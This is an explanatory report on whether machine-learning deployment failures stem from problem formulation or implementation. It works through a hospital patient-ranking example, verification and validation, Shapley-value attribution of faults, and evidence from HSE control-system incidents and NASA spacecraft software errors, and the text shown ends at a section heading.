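# Problem formulation or implementation: evidence on where machine-learning deployment failures originate

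## What it means to say that a failure began in the problem formulation

Machine-learning programs derive their behaviour from example data rather than from rules written out by a programmer. Hospitals, banks, employers and police forces use them to predict or rank things, such as which patients will fall ill or which borrowers will default. When one of these systems fails in use, the people responsible for it need to know whether its builders set it the wrong task, or chose a sensible task and then made a mistake in the data handling, code, training or daily running. Engineers and researchers often say that setting the wrong task is the main cause of failure. If they are right, organisations should spend more on deciding what to build and less on testing what they have built.

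*Problem formulation* is the work of turning a real-world aim into a task that a model can be trained to do. It includes deciding what to predict or do, for whom, and what counts as success. *Implementation* is the work of carrying out that formulation, from data pipelines and code through training to integration and operation. The central choice in a formulation is usually the *target variable*, the quantity that the model learns to predict. Often nobody has measured the quantity that matters, so the builders use a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, give the example of an employer who wants a model to find good sales staff. Because there is no agreed measure of "good" but sales can be measured, the task becomes predicting each applicant's sales.

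A company that wants to lose fewer customers could have a model predict which customers are likely to leave, estimate how long each will stay, or group them by behaviour. *From Business Problems to AI Solutions* (Trabelsi, Benzarti and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 published methods for turning a business problem into a machine-learning specification. Four gave partial guidance on choosing among such tasks and none gave systematic guidance, so practitioners have to rely largely on their own judgement.

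### One system from aim to use

Suppose a hospital group employs a few nurses who can make regular home visits to 300 people with long-term illnesses, out of 40,000 on its register. It commissions a model that ranks the whole register every Monday, and the nurses visit the patients at the top. Something can go wrong at every stage.

The managers state the aim as finding the sickest patients. But home visits help people whose condition responds to closer monitoring and better medication, and some of the sickest patients are in the last weeks of life and already have hospice care. The nurses therefore find patients at the top of the list whom they cannot help.

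No database records sickness directly, so the team chooses emergency admissions over the next twelve months as the target variable. People who live far from a hospital, or who put off going, have few admissions however ill they are. A nurse may notice that such a patient ranks 9,000th if she happens to know him, but otherwise she won't, because he never appears on her list.

The data come only from the group's own hospitals, so a woman who was admitted to a rival hospital three times last year looks healthy in these records. She too is missing from the list.

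A programmer leaves in the training data a field that clerks fill in only after an admission. That field predicts admissions almost perfectly in the historical records, so the model gets excellent test results. When the model is used, the field is still blank for everyone who will later be admitted, and the list the nurses receive bears little relation to who falls ill.

Some months after integration, the laboratory renames a column of blood results. The ranking program finds no values, treats the results as normal, and diabetic patients drop down the list overnight. In *Why Most AI Failures Are Systems Failures, Not Model Failures*, the engineer Rohan Vardhan (2026) ranks silent changes like this high among the common faults of working systems.

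Finally, the system is designed to alert the nurses whenever a patient's rank changes. They get 150 alerts a day and stop opening them, so a patient whom the model ranked correctly gets no visit.

In each of these cases, someone who needed a visit may not get one, and that outcome alone does not show which stage was at fault. Engineers face the same difficulty with real systems. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined incidents in the Microsoft services that run the GPT language models and found that an unexpected output could come from faulty hardware, a wrong setting, a code defect or misuse by a customer.

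### Specification errors and data faults

The mistaken aim and the mistaken target variable are formulation faults, while the leaked field and the renamed column are implementation faults. The missing hospital records and the unread alerts are harder to classify, and much of the disagreement in this subject is about faults like these.

A *data fault* is a defect in the data used to train or run a system, and it can stem from formulation, implementation or both. For example, a database might contain only a group's own records and lack regional ones. This gap is part of the formulation if the team decided at the outset that the group's records would do, but it is an implementation fault if the plan called for regional records and nobody connected the feed. The database looks the same in either case, so an investigator would need the planning documents, or an account from someone who was there,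 to tell which it was.

Testing can also fail to reveal faults in the data. Passi and Barocas describe policing models that use arrests as a proxy for crime. Arrests reflect where and whom the police choose to arrest, and the model reproduces that pattern. The builders then test the model on data from the same source, so a high score shows only that it predicts arrests well. When training and test labels are wrong in the same way, the builders cannot tell when the model errs.

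A *specification error* is a fault in the stated or implied requirements, such that a system meeting them perfectly would still fail its purpose. *Gathering Requirements*, a chapter of Christian Kästner's textbook *Machine Learning in Production*, makes the idea exact with a smartwatch that detects falls and calls for help. The chapter separates four things. Requirements describe what should happen in the world: a wearer who falls gets help. Assumptions connect the world to the software's inputs and outputs, for instance that the satellite position is accurate and that responders answer the call. The specification states which outputs should follow from which inputs, such as a call thirty seconds after a detected fall unless the wearer cancels. The implementation is the code and the model. Two conditions should then hold, where ⊨ means "is enough to guarantee":

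assumptions ∧ specification ⊨ requirements

implementation ⊨ specification

A watch that waits 120 seconds when the specification calls for 30 has an ordinary bug, which breaks the lower condition. A specification that omits the cancel button breaks the upper condition, even if the code follows the specification exactly. A false assumption also breaks the upper condition, as in Kästner's real example, Lufthansa Flight 2904, which overran the runway at Warsaw in 1993. Its software blocked the thrust reversers, which help to slow the aircraft, unless each landing gear carried at least 6.3 tons or the wheels were turning faster than 72 knots. In rain and strong wind, neither was true for several seconds after touchdown. The requirement (no reverse thrust in the air) was sound and the code matched the specification, but the designers had wrongly assumed that an aircraft on the ground would always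 meet one of the two tests.

Specification errors are a wider class than faults of problem formulation, because they include every breach of the upper condition as well as requirements that are wrong. The hospital's rule of one alert per change of rank is a specification error, since software that follows it perfectly still sends the nurses too many alerts, but the rule has nothing to do with what the model predicts. Evidence that bad requirements cause most failures therefore doesn't show that bad problem formulation does.

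### Verification and validation

Engineers use *verification* to mean checking whether a system meets its specification, and *validation* to mean checking whether the specification is the right one. For the patient ranking, verification would include measuring how well the model predicts admissions in records held back from training, and confirming that the laboratory feed arrives. A correctly built model with the wrong target variable passes these checks. To validate the ranking, the hospital needs evidence that doesn't depend on the specification. It could ask nurses to assess a random sample of patients from the whole register, including those ranked low, and compare their judgement with the list. That takes staff time, and managers who see good test results have little reason to pay for it.

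The safety engineer Nancy Leveson makes the same distinction in *Are You Sure Your Software Will Not Kill Anyone?*, a 2020 column in Communications of the ACM. She writes that testing can show only that software is consistent with its requirements, and does not detect flaws in the requirements themselves. But a system that passes its tests and then fails does not necessarily have a bad specification. The leaked field in the hospital's model was an implementation fault, and testing missed it because the test records contained the same field.

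### Deployment failure and project failure

A *deployment failure* is harm or malfunction from a system in use. A *project failure* is a project that is abandoned or does not deliver its intended value, whether or not anyone used the result. If the hospital's managers and nurses argue for a year about whom the visits are for and then cancel the contract, the project has failed, but the model has not harmed any patient. Writers on machine learning often cite studies of one kind of failure to support claims about the other. Trabelsi and colleagues, for example, call the gap between business problem and technical task a recurring root cause, based on 65 interviews about failed projects. Those interviews cannot show how often the same gap causes harm once a system is running.

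Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, show how much the reasons for abandoning AI systems can differ between public records and practitioners' accounts. They collected 91 cases of abandoned systems, 77 of them already deployed, from a public repository of AI incidents and controversies. They also surveyed practitioners and obtained 17 cases, comprising 12 abandoned systems and five that the respondent thought the organisation should have abandoned. Ethical concerns such as discrimination or surveillance contributed to 81 of the 91 repository cases but only three of the 17 survey cases. Development problems were the most common reason in the survey, contributing to 14 cases. The survey is very small, and a repository of public controversies will naturally contain many ethical complaints. The counts also don't establish where the faults began, because they record reasons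 for abandonment, and "development problems" includes both an unmeasurable target variable and weak model performance.

Selection affects the record of deployment failures in two opposite ways. A team that discovers early that it cannot measure its target may stop, and its mistake never enters the record. One respondent's team stopped work on a model for finding high-risk labour operations for this reason. On the other hand, testing catches many implementation faults before release but few wrong targets, so wrong targets could be over-represented among the systems that reach users. Nobody can infer the cause of deployment failures from a list of cancelled projects without knowing which effect is larger.

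### The claim and three ways to test it

Villamizar, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Concerns When Specifying Machine Learning-Enabled Systems*, write that most problems in software, with or without machine learning, "come from poor requirements rather than faulty implementation". They cite no source for this claim. In the next sentence they cite Kästner for a different point, that a model's learned behaviour can be wrong even when the learning algorithm is correct. The paper presents a method for specifying machine-learning systems, and the claim appears in its background section as a reason such methods matter, not as a finding.

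Kästner's chapter contains a very similar sentence with "many" in place of "most", and adds that such problems, including those of safety, fairness and security, are difficult to fix later. Leveson, who is writing about software that controls physical equipment, goes much further. She writes that virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements, and that none of the hundreds she has seen in 40 years came from a faulty implementation of correct, complete and safe requirements. But few real requirements are complete, so under her wording an investigator who finds any gap in them can attribute the accident to requirements, whatever else went wrong.

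Johnson and Holloway (2006) made that objection in *Questioning the Role of Requirements Engineering*. They argued that hindsight bias leads investigators to conclude that someone failed to capture a requirement, because engineers would have fixed the problem had they known of it. Their main example is an airliner engine that shut down in flight after both channels of its electronic controller failed. On one channel, memory errors had caused integrity checks to fail. An analyst could blame a missing requirement, a detailed design decision about how to fill unused memory, or a failure to test the design against an existing requirement for resilience. The other channel had cracked solder joints, which an analyst looking for requirements problems might overlook. Johnson and Holloway also distrusted the older software statistics behind the claim, because the share of failures attributed to requirements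 depends on the classification scheme.

Vardhan, by contrast, holds that most real-world AI failures originate in data pipelines, infrastructure and operations. He appeals to post-incident analyses across the industry but cites none. He distinguishes the model from the systems around it, so it is unclear where he would place a failure caused by a well-built model with the wrong target variable.

Some of this disagreement goes away once people specify what "most" measures. The claim can mean that the formulation or the requirements are the source of most failures by number, most of the severe harm, or most of the avoidable cost.

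The frequency version is closest to Villamizar and colleagues' wording, but operators' records are evidence against it for one class of failure. Papasian and Underwood (2020), in *How ML Breaks*, reviewed a decade of outages in one large Google pipeline and found that most had more to do with the pipeline being spread over many machines than with machine learning. At Microsoft, Chen and colleagues traced severe incidents to infrastructure (27.2%), configuration (24.5%), code bugs (21.5%), customers' usage (14.1%) and operators' errors (12.7%). Their scheme has no category for a wrongly formulated problem, perhaps because such problems were rare, or because a wrong target variable seldom sets off an alarm and so seldom becomes an incident.

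Leveson's version of the claim is about severity. Testing it requires a set of serious accidents and investigators with enough access to learn how each system was developed. The cost version follows from Kästner's remark about late repairs. It is the hardest to test because it requires estimating what an earlier correction would have cost and counting both the money lost on cancelled projects and the harm from deployed ones.

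Counting faults, counting missed patients and estimating avoidable cost can give different answers for the same system. Suppose the hospital's laboratory feed breaks twelve times in two years and an engineer repairs it within a day each time, while the wrong target variable stays in use throughout. There are twelve implementation faults and one formulation fault, but the wrong target probably causes far more missed patients. Nearly all of its cost was avoidable if an hour's talk with three nurses would have exposed the mistake at the start, but little of it was if no better measure of need existed then.

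The evidence comes from older studies of conventional software, interviews and surveys, bug reports and operators' records, incident databases and official investigations. More direct tests come from traces of language-model agents and from repair experiments, which change one part of a system to see whether the failure goes away. In learned systems, though, the data partly specify what the system should do, which makes it harder to separate problem formulation from implementation.

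## Why learned systems blur the line between specification and implementation

Testers of conventional software can compare its output with a written rule. Kästner (2025), in *Machine Learning in Production*, gives the example of a function that returns the date after a given date. Its specification names the Gregorian calendar, so a single wrong date is a bug, and nobody would accept a version that gets 99% of dates right. If the customer needed the Hebrew calendar, the code is correct but the specification is wrong. Testers can easily tell the two faults apart because someone wrote the specification before the code.

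Developers of a model that looks for cancer in radiology images can write "determine whether the image shows signs of cancer", but they use machine learning because they cannot write down which patterns of pixels should count. Instead, they have a set of images with diagnoses, which Kästner describes as partial or implicit specifications. One wrong prediction is no reason to reject the model, and a model that is right 90% of the time may be good enough for its purpose. Kästner therefore advises against the term "model bug".

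### The model as a specification

Kästner compares machine learning with the work of a requirements engineer, who interviews people with conflicting needs and generalises from their answers to a specification. A learning algorithm generalises from data to a model, and standard tools then turn the model into a running service with little handwritten code. On this view, the trained model is itself a specification. If the data led to the wrong rules, the system can behave wrongly even when the training and serving code works exactly as documented.

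Taken literally, the idea that the trained model is the specification would make almost every model error a specification error. Suppose the team behind the hospital's patient-ranking model had planned to use only information available on the day of the ranking, but a programmer mistakenly left in a field that clerks fill in only after an admission. Most engineers would call that an implementation fault. Under this definition, though, the service that runs the model is following its specification, so the leaked field is a specification error. So is a training run that stopped too early, or a script that scrambled the labels. Only faults that arise after training, such as the renamed laboratory column, would still count as implementation errors. A researcher who used this definition could conclude from the definition alone that specification errors dominate.

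Kästner offers the comparison as one possible view and doesn't use it to count failures. He uses it to support the narrower point that, without a prior statement of the correct outputs, developers can only test whether a model fits its purpose, which is validation rather than verification. That seems right for the model as a whole, but developers can often specify some of the behaviour they want. For example, a credit model should never offer a customer a lower limit because her income is higher, and slightly cropping the edge of a scan should not change the diagnosis. Kästner calls such rules partial specifications. Testers can check them without knowing the right answer for any particular case, and a model that breaks one has failed verification in the ordinary sense.

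Villamizar and colleagues describe a different proposal, by the requirements researcher Daniel Berry. He defines a learned system's specification as the measures used to evaluate it, the acceptable values of those measures, and the information about its context that justifies them. In a screening programme where one patient in 2,000 has cancer, a model that always answers "no cancer" is right more than 99.9% of the time but detects no cancers. If the team asked only for 99% accuracy, this model meets the specification, so the specification is at fault. The implementation is at fault if the team asked for a model that detects 95% of cancers but careless training produced one that detects 70%.

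Berry's definition is better for studying where failures begin because it leaves open which kind of fault is more common. But it requires someone to have set the measures and values before training. Villamizar and colleagues say that teams rarely build learned systems from comprehensive specifications, and Kästner points out that such specifications are rare in ordinary software too. The two kinds of software therefore differ partly in degree.

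### Measuring something nobody can observe

Berry's measures compare a model's predictions with labels, but the labels may be poor stand-ins for what the builders care about. Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, analyse this problem with ideas from the social sciences. Social scientists call things that nobody can observe directly, such as socioeconomic status, teacher effectiveness and an offender's risk of reoffending, *constructs*. Researchers infer them from things they can observe using a *measurement model*, which relates the two statistically. Using income to represent socioeconomic status is a simple measurement model. It assumes that the two rise and fall together, so it ranks a retired surgeon with a large house and a small pension too low.

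A proxy is a special case of a measurement model, according to *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021), which builds on Jacobs and Wallach's framework. In its example, a system uses past salary to represent employee quality, so people whom earlier employers underpaid look like worse employees. Jacobs and Wallach want builders to state and test such assumptions before using the measurements. If builders skip that step, the assumption remains in the specification unexamined.

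Writing about tests of generative AI, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, divide measurement into four levels. The hospital's ranking shows how they help to locate a fault:

- The *background concept* is the loose idea, here a patient's need for a home visit.
- The *systematized concept* is an explicit definition of it, such as having an illness that regular monitoring would improve within a year.
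- The *measurement instrument* is the procedure, here counting emergency admissions in the hospital group's records.
- The *measurements* are the counts for individual patients.

Wallach and colleagues observe that machine-learning practitioners appear to jump straight from the background concept to the instrument. The hospital's team did this, so it had no explicit definition to compare admissions with. A wrong label in the training file can come from either formulation or implementation. A bad definition or a badly chosen instrument is a formulation fault. If a clerk enters one woman's admission under another woman's name, the fault is one of implementation, because the instrument is unchanged.

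### How one team arrived at its target variable

Teams do not always start with a concept and then choose how to measure it. Passi and Barocas drew on six months of fieldwork in 2017 at a large American e-commerce company, where one of them worked as a data scientist. A subsidiary sold car dealers the details of people who wanted a loan but had poor or short credit histories. Its managers wanted to improve the "quality" of these leads so that dealers would keep buying them. Some staff judged quality by the applicant's salary, others by whether the dealer had the desired car in stock. They settled on defining it as whether a particular dealer would finance that person, so the task became matching applicants to dealers.

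The company had processed close to two million leads that year, but few dealers told it whom they had approved. The data scientists could not train a matching model without those decisions, so the team turned to credit scores. The company had scores for about a tenth of its leads, and only as ranges, because it could not legally get exact scores from credit bureaus without the applicant's consent. The ranges also varied by supplier. The analysts pointed out that applicants with scores above 500 were much more likely to get a loan, and the task became predicting whether a score was above 500. The team was now using that threshold as a proxy for dealers' decisions, which were a proxy for whether a person could get finance, which was a proxy for the quality of the lead.

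Too many of the known scores fell between 476 and 525, on both sides of the threshold, and the best models did only slightly better than chance. Free outside data did not help, and the team decided against buying commercial data because it could not check in advance whether the data would be useful. Two months later the company halted the project. The data scientist blamed the data, but a business analyst blamed the problem itself, because everyone in this population had trouble getting credit, for thousands of reasons that the data did not capture.

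Both explanations fit the events. The wide ranges were a data fault, but they mattered so much only because the team had made 500 the dividing line. It did that because it lacked the dealers' decisions. An investigator could go back further and blame the company for giving dealers too little reason to share those decisions. An accurate model might also have caused trouble, because it would have recommended only people with scores above 500, even if dealers had previously financed people with lower scores.

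Standard guides to data mining tend to treat problem formulation mainly as the first phase of a project. In the project Passi and Barocas studied, the team changed the formulation several times in response to the available data. They chose the case because formulation was especially visible in it, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens, and nobody ever used the model. But an investigator who assumes that the formulation was complete before anyone handled the data would misread a project like this.

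### Data faults that can fall on either side

The choice of label is the clearest example of an ambiguous data fault. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023) use the term *target variable bias* for systematic differences between the outcome that experts care about and its imperfect proxy in the available data. Past interventions are one source of this bias. In the hospital, the nurses' visits prevent some admissions, so the patients who benefited most appear in next year's training data as people who did not need a visit. The formulation is at fault if the team never considered this effect, whereas the implementation is at fault if the team planned to correct for it and a script skipped the correction.

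Unrepresentative samples raise the same difficulty. Suppose the ranking model was trained on data from two city hospitals and does badly on rural patients. Kästner notes that when a group is also scarce in the test data, poor results for that group barely affect overall accuracy, so testing may not reveal the problem. He compares checking whether training data are representative to a requirements engineer's concern with consulting everyone affected, which would make this a specification fault. As with the missing regional records, that is right only if the team chose the narrow sample, not if it asked for data from more hospitals and the transfers failed.

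Often nobody has written down which records the model needs. In *Causal Models in Requirement Specifications for Machine Learning*, Heyn (2025) calls specifying data requirements a continuing challenge and proposes deriving them from a causal model, which sets out explicitly what influences what. For the hospital, a causal model would show that distance from a hospital affects admissions independently of illness. The team could then require rural records and check that they had arrived. An investigator would also have a document to consult after a failure.

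Sensor drift can produce a fault in a system that was sound at launch. For example, patients might measure their blood pressure at home with cuffs that read slightly lower each year. If the maintenance plan calls for annual recalibration and nobody does it, the fault is in operation, and therefore in implementation. If the designers assumed that the cuffs would stay accurate, that assumption is a specification error, even though the model has the right target variable.

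The hardest case is when no document mentions the cuffs. One investigator might say that the operators breached an implied requirement, because any competent team would take recalibration for granted. Another might call the same omission a specification error, because the requirement was missing. They agree on the facts and disagree only about what a competent team takes for granted. The lack of a written sampling plan leaves room for the same disagreement.

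### Dividing a failure between two faults

A system can also have both kinds of fault, and repairing one may help little until the other is repaired. Suppose the hospital's ranking has the wrong target variable and a broken laboratory feed, and makes 100 harmful errors per 1,000 patients. Correcting only the target reduces the errors to 90, because predicting the better target requires blood results that never arrive. Repairing only the feed reduces them to 85, because the model still predicts the wrong target, though more accurately. Doing both reduces them to 20.

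The two repairs together prevent 80 errors, and the share credited to each depends on which comes first.

| Order of repair | Errors credited to formulation | Errors credited to implementation |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation first | 10 | 70 |
| Implementation first | 65 | 15 |
| Average of the two orders | 37.5 | 42.5 |

The average is known as the *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among those who contributed to it. Each fault receives its average contribution over all possible orders of repair:

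formulation = ½ × [(100 − 90) + (85 − 20)] = 37.5

implementation = ½ × [(100 − 85) + (90 − 20)] = 42.5

On their own, the two repairs prevent 10 and 15 errors. Another 55 disappear only when the team makes both repairs, and the averaging assigns half of those to each fault. This equal split follows from the assumption that both orders of repair deserve equal weight, rather than from any fact about the hospital. That assumption is doubtful if, for instance, the team could not have trained a model on the new target until the feed worked.

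The result also depends on how finely the analyst divides the faults. Suppose the wrong target is really two faults, a wrong outcome and a wrong time horizon, and correcting one without the other achieves nothing. The hospital's error rates are unchanged, but there are now three faults and six possible orders. Averaging over those orders attributes 46.7 errors to the two formulation faults together and 33.3 to implementation, so formulation becomes the larger cause. If the analyst splits the implementation fault this way instead, formulation falls to 28.3 and implementation rises to 51.7.

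The calculation also assumes that "repaired" has a definite meaning, but many target variables are better than emergency admissions, and a different replacement would have produced different numbers. It treats all harmful errors as equally serious. The shares also don't determine which repair a manager should make first. If the hospital can afford only one repair and both cost the same, it should repair the feed, which prevents 15 errors rather than 10. Neither fault accounts for the 20 errors that remain after both repairs.

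### Rules for choosing one cause

To calculate these shares, an analyst needs the error rate in all four states of the system, which only repair experiments are likely to supply. Most researchers instead read a description of the failure and choose one cause using an *attribution rule*. Suppose the hospital's team chose the target in January, the feed broke in June, and engineers fixed the feed but kept the target. Four common rules then lead to these verdicts.

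| Rule | Verdict | Tendency |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest cause | Formulation | Favours formulation, since teams usually choose a target before building |
| Cause nearest the harm | Implementation | Favours faults in operation |
| Cause whose removal would have helped most | Implementation (15 errors against 10) | Depends on which other faults remain |
| Part actually repaired | Implementation | Favours faults that are quick and cheap to repair |

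The third rule is arguably the best measure of importance, but in this example its result depends on a difference of five errors and excludes the 55 that neither repair prevents alone. The earliest-cause rule also needs a stopping point, as the car-loan project showed, because almost any decision can be traced to an earlier one.

Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, classified 156 severe incidents in services that run large language models. Their rule for incidents with several contributing factors resembles the earliest-cause rule. They chose the factor that appeared earliest in the incident summary. But engineers may not mention factors in the order they occurred. A summary may well open with the component that failed last, because the engineer noticed it first, and the rule would then select the cause nearest the harm.

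To check consistency, Ranganathan and colleagues labelled 31 of the incidents a second time and obtained a Cohen's kappa of 0.89, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is strong evidence that engineers can apply the rulebook in the same way, but not that the rule finds the right cause, since two people can agree on which factor comes first in a paragraph even if that factor didn't cause the incident. The study also records the cause of each incident separately from the action that ended it. This is sensible because operators ended many incidents by rerouting traffic or moving work to other machines, which can restore a service without removing the original fault.

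Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, had a language model read records of coding agents' work and name one primary failure in each unsuccessful session: the one whose prevention would have most improved the outcome. They instructed the model to choose a concrete defect over a failure to detect it, so it should not name poor testing merely because testing would have caught a bug. It could choose an earlier cause only if the record showed that cause directly and preventing it would also have prevented the later problems. These safeguards are reasonable, but the model still had to estimate what prevention would have changed, because nobody reran the sessions with one fault removed.

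Li and colleagues limited each session to one failure because a statistical method they used for comparison accepts only one category per observation. With that limit, they sorted the failures into 538 categories. When they let the judging model report every distinct failure in a session, they obtained 1,473.

The judging model must also assess each piece of work against what the user had asked for at that point in the session, so an agent that misunderstands a request can receive a failure label. But if a user asks for the wrong thing, gets exactly that and never complains, the session counts as a success.

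## Evidence from conventional software and control systems

Engineers blamed requirements for most software failures well before machine learning came into wide use, and some counts of failures supported them. The UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), published one such count in 1995 for control systems, the electronics and software that run industrial machinery. HSE kept the same analysis in the second edition of its booklet, *Out of control* (2003).

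The booklet covers 34 incidents, including a fatal crushing, an amputation and the listing of a drilling rig. HSE classified each incident by the phase of the system's life in which its primary cause arose. *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* (FM Link, 2004) lists the share of incidents in each phase. The counts below are the whole numbers that best fit those shares.

| Phase of the primary cause | Share | Incidents |
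|---|---|---|
| Specification | 44% | 15 |
| Changes after commissioning (after setting up and testing on site) | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

Specification is the largest group, but 19 of the 34 incidents had their primary cause elsewhere, so 44% is a plurality rather than a majority. The sample is also small. Wilson's method, a standard one for small samples, gives this 95% confidence interval for a share p = 15/34, with n = 34 and z = 1.96:

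[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n) = 0.447 ± 0.158

The interval runs from roughly 29% to 61%, so the true share could be under a third or well over half.

Even that range holds only if the incidents were a random sample of control-system failures. HSE wanted to raise awareness with case studies of obvious, preventable defects, and an omission from a specification arguably suits that purpose better than an obscure component fault. Companies also investigate very few incidents in detail. Johnson and Bowell, in *Using Software Development Standards to Analyse Accidents*, describe interviews at ten sites. One company had 750 incidents a year, investigated six in detail and made a special investigation of the control system in only one.

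Choosing the primary cause is difficult even when the facts are clear. Johnson and Bowell analyse a death at an American gravel plant, where a mechanic was clearing frozen material from a mill with two rotating screws. When a faulty circuit breaker tripped and stopped the mill, he went back to work inside it without switching the mill off. The foreman and an electrician reset the breaker while examining it, and the mill restarted and killed him. About three months earlier, someone had reprogrammed the controller, which unintentionally made machines restart after a power failure if their switches were still on.

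Under HSE's scheme, the reprogramming counts as a change after commissioning. But nobody had locked out the power during the repair, which is a fault in operation and maintenance. If the requirement that the mill stay off after a power failure was never written down, an investigator could also blame the specification.

Johnson and Bowell present a classification, from a later HSE project, that puts inadequate specification in the same group as design and development, so a chart of those groups would not show specification separately. In *Learning from incidents involving electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, Bowell, Cleland and Emmet planned a successor to the 1995 study with more incidents. They accepted that an engineer and a usability expert might assess the causes of the same incident differently, and that both views might be equally valid.

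### Errors found before launch

Nancy Leveson's 2020 column blamed unsafe requirements for virtually all accidents involving software. She had already made this argument about spacecraft in *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, which says that almost all software-related aerospace accidents involve flawed requirements and misunderstandings about what the software should do. The data she cites there come from a study of 387 software errors that testers had found in the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft.

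That study is Lutz (1993), *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*. Robyn Lutz, of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which runs planetary missions for NASA, classified 209 of the errors as safety-related because their effects could have been significant or catastrophic. Voyager had 87 of these and Galileo 122. She sorted them into four kinds:

- *Behavioural faults*, in which a function was present but did not follow the requirements, made up 52% of the safety-related errors on Voyager and 47% on Galileo.
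- *Operating faults* were missing operations, often a check on whether input data were reasonable.
- *Conditional faults* were nearly always wrong values in a condition or limit. Of all the conditional faults, 73% were safety-related.
- *Interface faults* were incorrect interactions with other parts of the system.

Lutz then asked what human error had led to each fault, and what flaw in the development process had made that error likely. The main human error behind the behavioural, operating and conditional faults, which can look like bad implementation, was a failure to recognise or understand the requirements. The most common process flaw behind them was that nobody had identified the requirement. Interface faults came overwhelmingly from poor communication between teams, often between software developers and systems engineers. She concluded that safety-related errors originate in inadequate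 requirements, whereas other errors more often involve inadequate design.

Her requirements category is broader than specification error. Missing requirements played a part in nearly half of the safety-related errors in which someone had failed to recognise a requirement. In many of the others, the requirement presumably existed and a developer misunderstood it. Code that breaks the specification because a developer misread a sound requirement is an implementation fault, although a vague document may have contributed to the mistake. Testers caught all these errors before launch, so none of them was a deployment failure, and the study is only indirect evidence about the causes of accidents.

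### Anomalies after launch

Lutz later studied spacecraft in operation. Lutz and Mikulski, in *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution*, examined 189 critical anomaly reports from seven spacecraft. Operators write such a report whenever a system behaves differently from what they expect, so the reports are not limited to known defects. In 145 cases the response was a change to something other than the flight software, such as a procedure or a document. The other 44 reports concerned the flight software itself:

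| Response | Reports |
|---|---|
| Change to code only | 15 |
| New requirement | 11 |
| Change to design logic | 9 |
| Correction of a faulty earlier patch | 2 |
| Existing emergency command sent | 1 |
| Planned fix not carried out | 1 |
| Not classified | 5 |

Code and design fixes outnumber new requirements 24 to 11. Lutz and Mikulski were surprised that the changes to requirements rarely corrected an earlier mistake. All 11 added something that nobody had specified. Seven dealt with rare events, such as a cloud of debris that temporarily stopped a spacecraft from determining its position. The other four compensated for hardware problems. On one spacecraft, for instance, a damaged solar panel could not deploy as planned, so engineers added a capability to the software.

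The solar-panel case shows that attributing a failure to the part repaired can misidentify its cause. The panel broke, but engineers could change only the software from Earth, so the incident appears in the table as a new requirement. Without the four hardware cases, missing requirements account for seven of the 44 reports, or 16%.

Lutz and Mikulski checked whether operators had hidden bad software requirements by working around them on the ground. They found six flight-software problems that operators had handled in other ways, and judged that none would have changed the flight-software requirements. Their later paper, *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* (2004), uses a broader count that includes seven critical anomalies in which engineers met a newly discovered requirement by changing a procedure, such as sending only one stream of data at a time. That brings the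 total to 18 of nearly 200 critical reports.

Lutz and Mikulski suggest as one explanation that testing had already removed most faults in the requirements. That would reconcile their results with Lutz's 1993 findings, but their 2004 paper shows that the share of requirements faults was also low during testing. Testers of the twin Mars Exploration Rovers filed 218 reports that led to flight-software changes, and 46 of them (21%) involved missing or incomplete requirements.

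The change in method probably matters more. In 1993 Lutz traced each error to a human mistake and a flaw in the process, whereas she and Mikulski later classified anomalies mainly by what engineers changed. The fixes they classed as code-only include an adjustment to a timeout value. The 1993 method could have classed a wrong timeout as a conditional fault and traced it to a missed or misunderstood requirement.

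### Five accidents, coded twice

Leveson's own evidence is five spacecraft accidents. She writes that in all but perhaps one, the software did exactly what its designers required and the requirements were wrong. The same five appear in a NASA dataset of 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023, most of them in aerospace. Prokop, in *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, recorded for each incident whether extra code could have averted it and whether it involved a traditional programming error.

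| Accident | What happened, according to Leveson | Prokop's coding |
|---|---|---|
| Ariane 5 rocket, 1996 | Software reused from Ariane 4 could not store the new rocket's higher horizontal speed | Programming error |
| SOHO solar observatory, 1998 | A revised command procedure left out a step that re-enabled an automatic function | Missing code |
| Mars Climate Orbiter, 1999 | Ground software supplied thruster data in English rather than metric units | Neither |
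| Mars Polar Lander, 1999 | Software probably mistook a signal from the unfolding legs for touchdown and shut off the engines | Missing code |
| Titan/Centaur rocket, 1999 | An engineer entered a wrong constant | Programming error |

Leveson's possible exception is Titan/Centaur, where the wrong constant was a typing error. She and Prokop disagree about Ariane 5, and both positions are reasonable. The project's partners had agreed to leave the new rocket's trajectory out of the specification, so reviewers had little chance of noticing that the old software was unsuitable, but the programmers could have included a simple range check. Prokop does not try to establish root causes, and notes that the software in all 55 cases arguably performed exactly as programmed.

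Leveson reports conflicting accounts of why the Mars Climate Orbiter was lost. The official investigators recommended training programmers to follow the interface specification, which implies that the code violated it. The developers agreed that the specification required metric units, and said the team had replaced an old thruster equation without noticing that it contained a conversion factor of 4.45. But James Oberg claimed in *IEEE Spectrum* that JPL had never specified the units. The accident was an implementation fault if the developers are right, but a specification error if Oberg is.

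The Mars Polar Lander fits Leveson's argument better. Engineers knew that the leg sensors gave a false signal when the legs deployed, and the flight software was supposed to guard against premature touchdown signals. But the software requirements did not describe the false signal, and the designers did not allow for it. This detail comes from an unusually informative investigation. Leveson complains that several of the official reports attributed failure to software without examining in depth how the error got there.

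### Whether severity explains the difference

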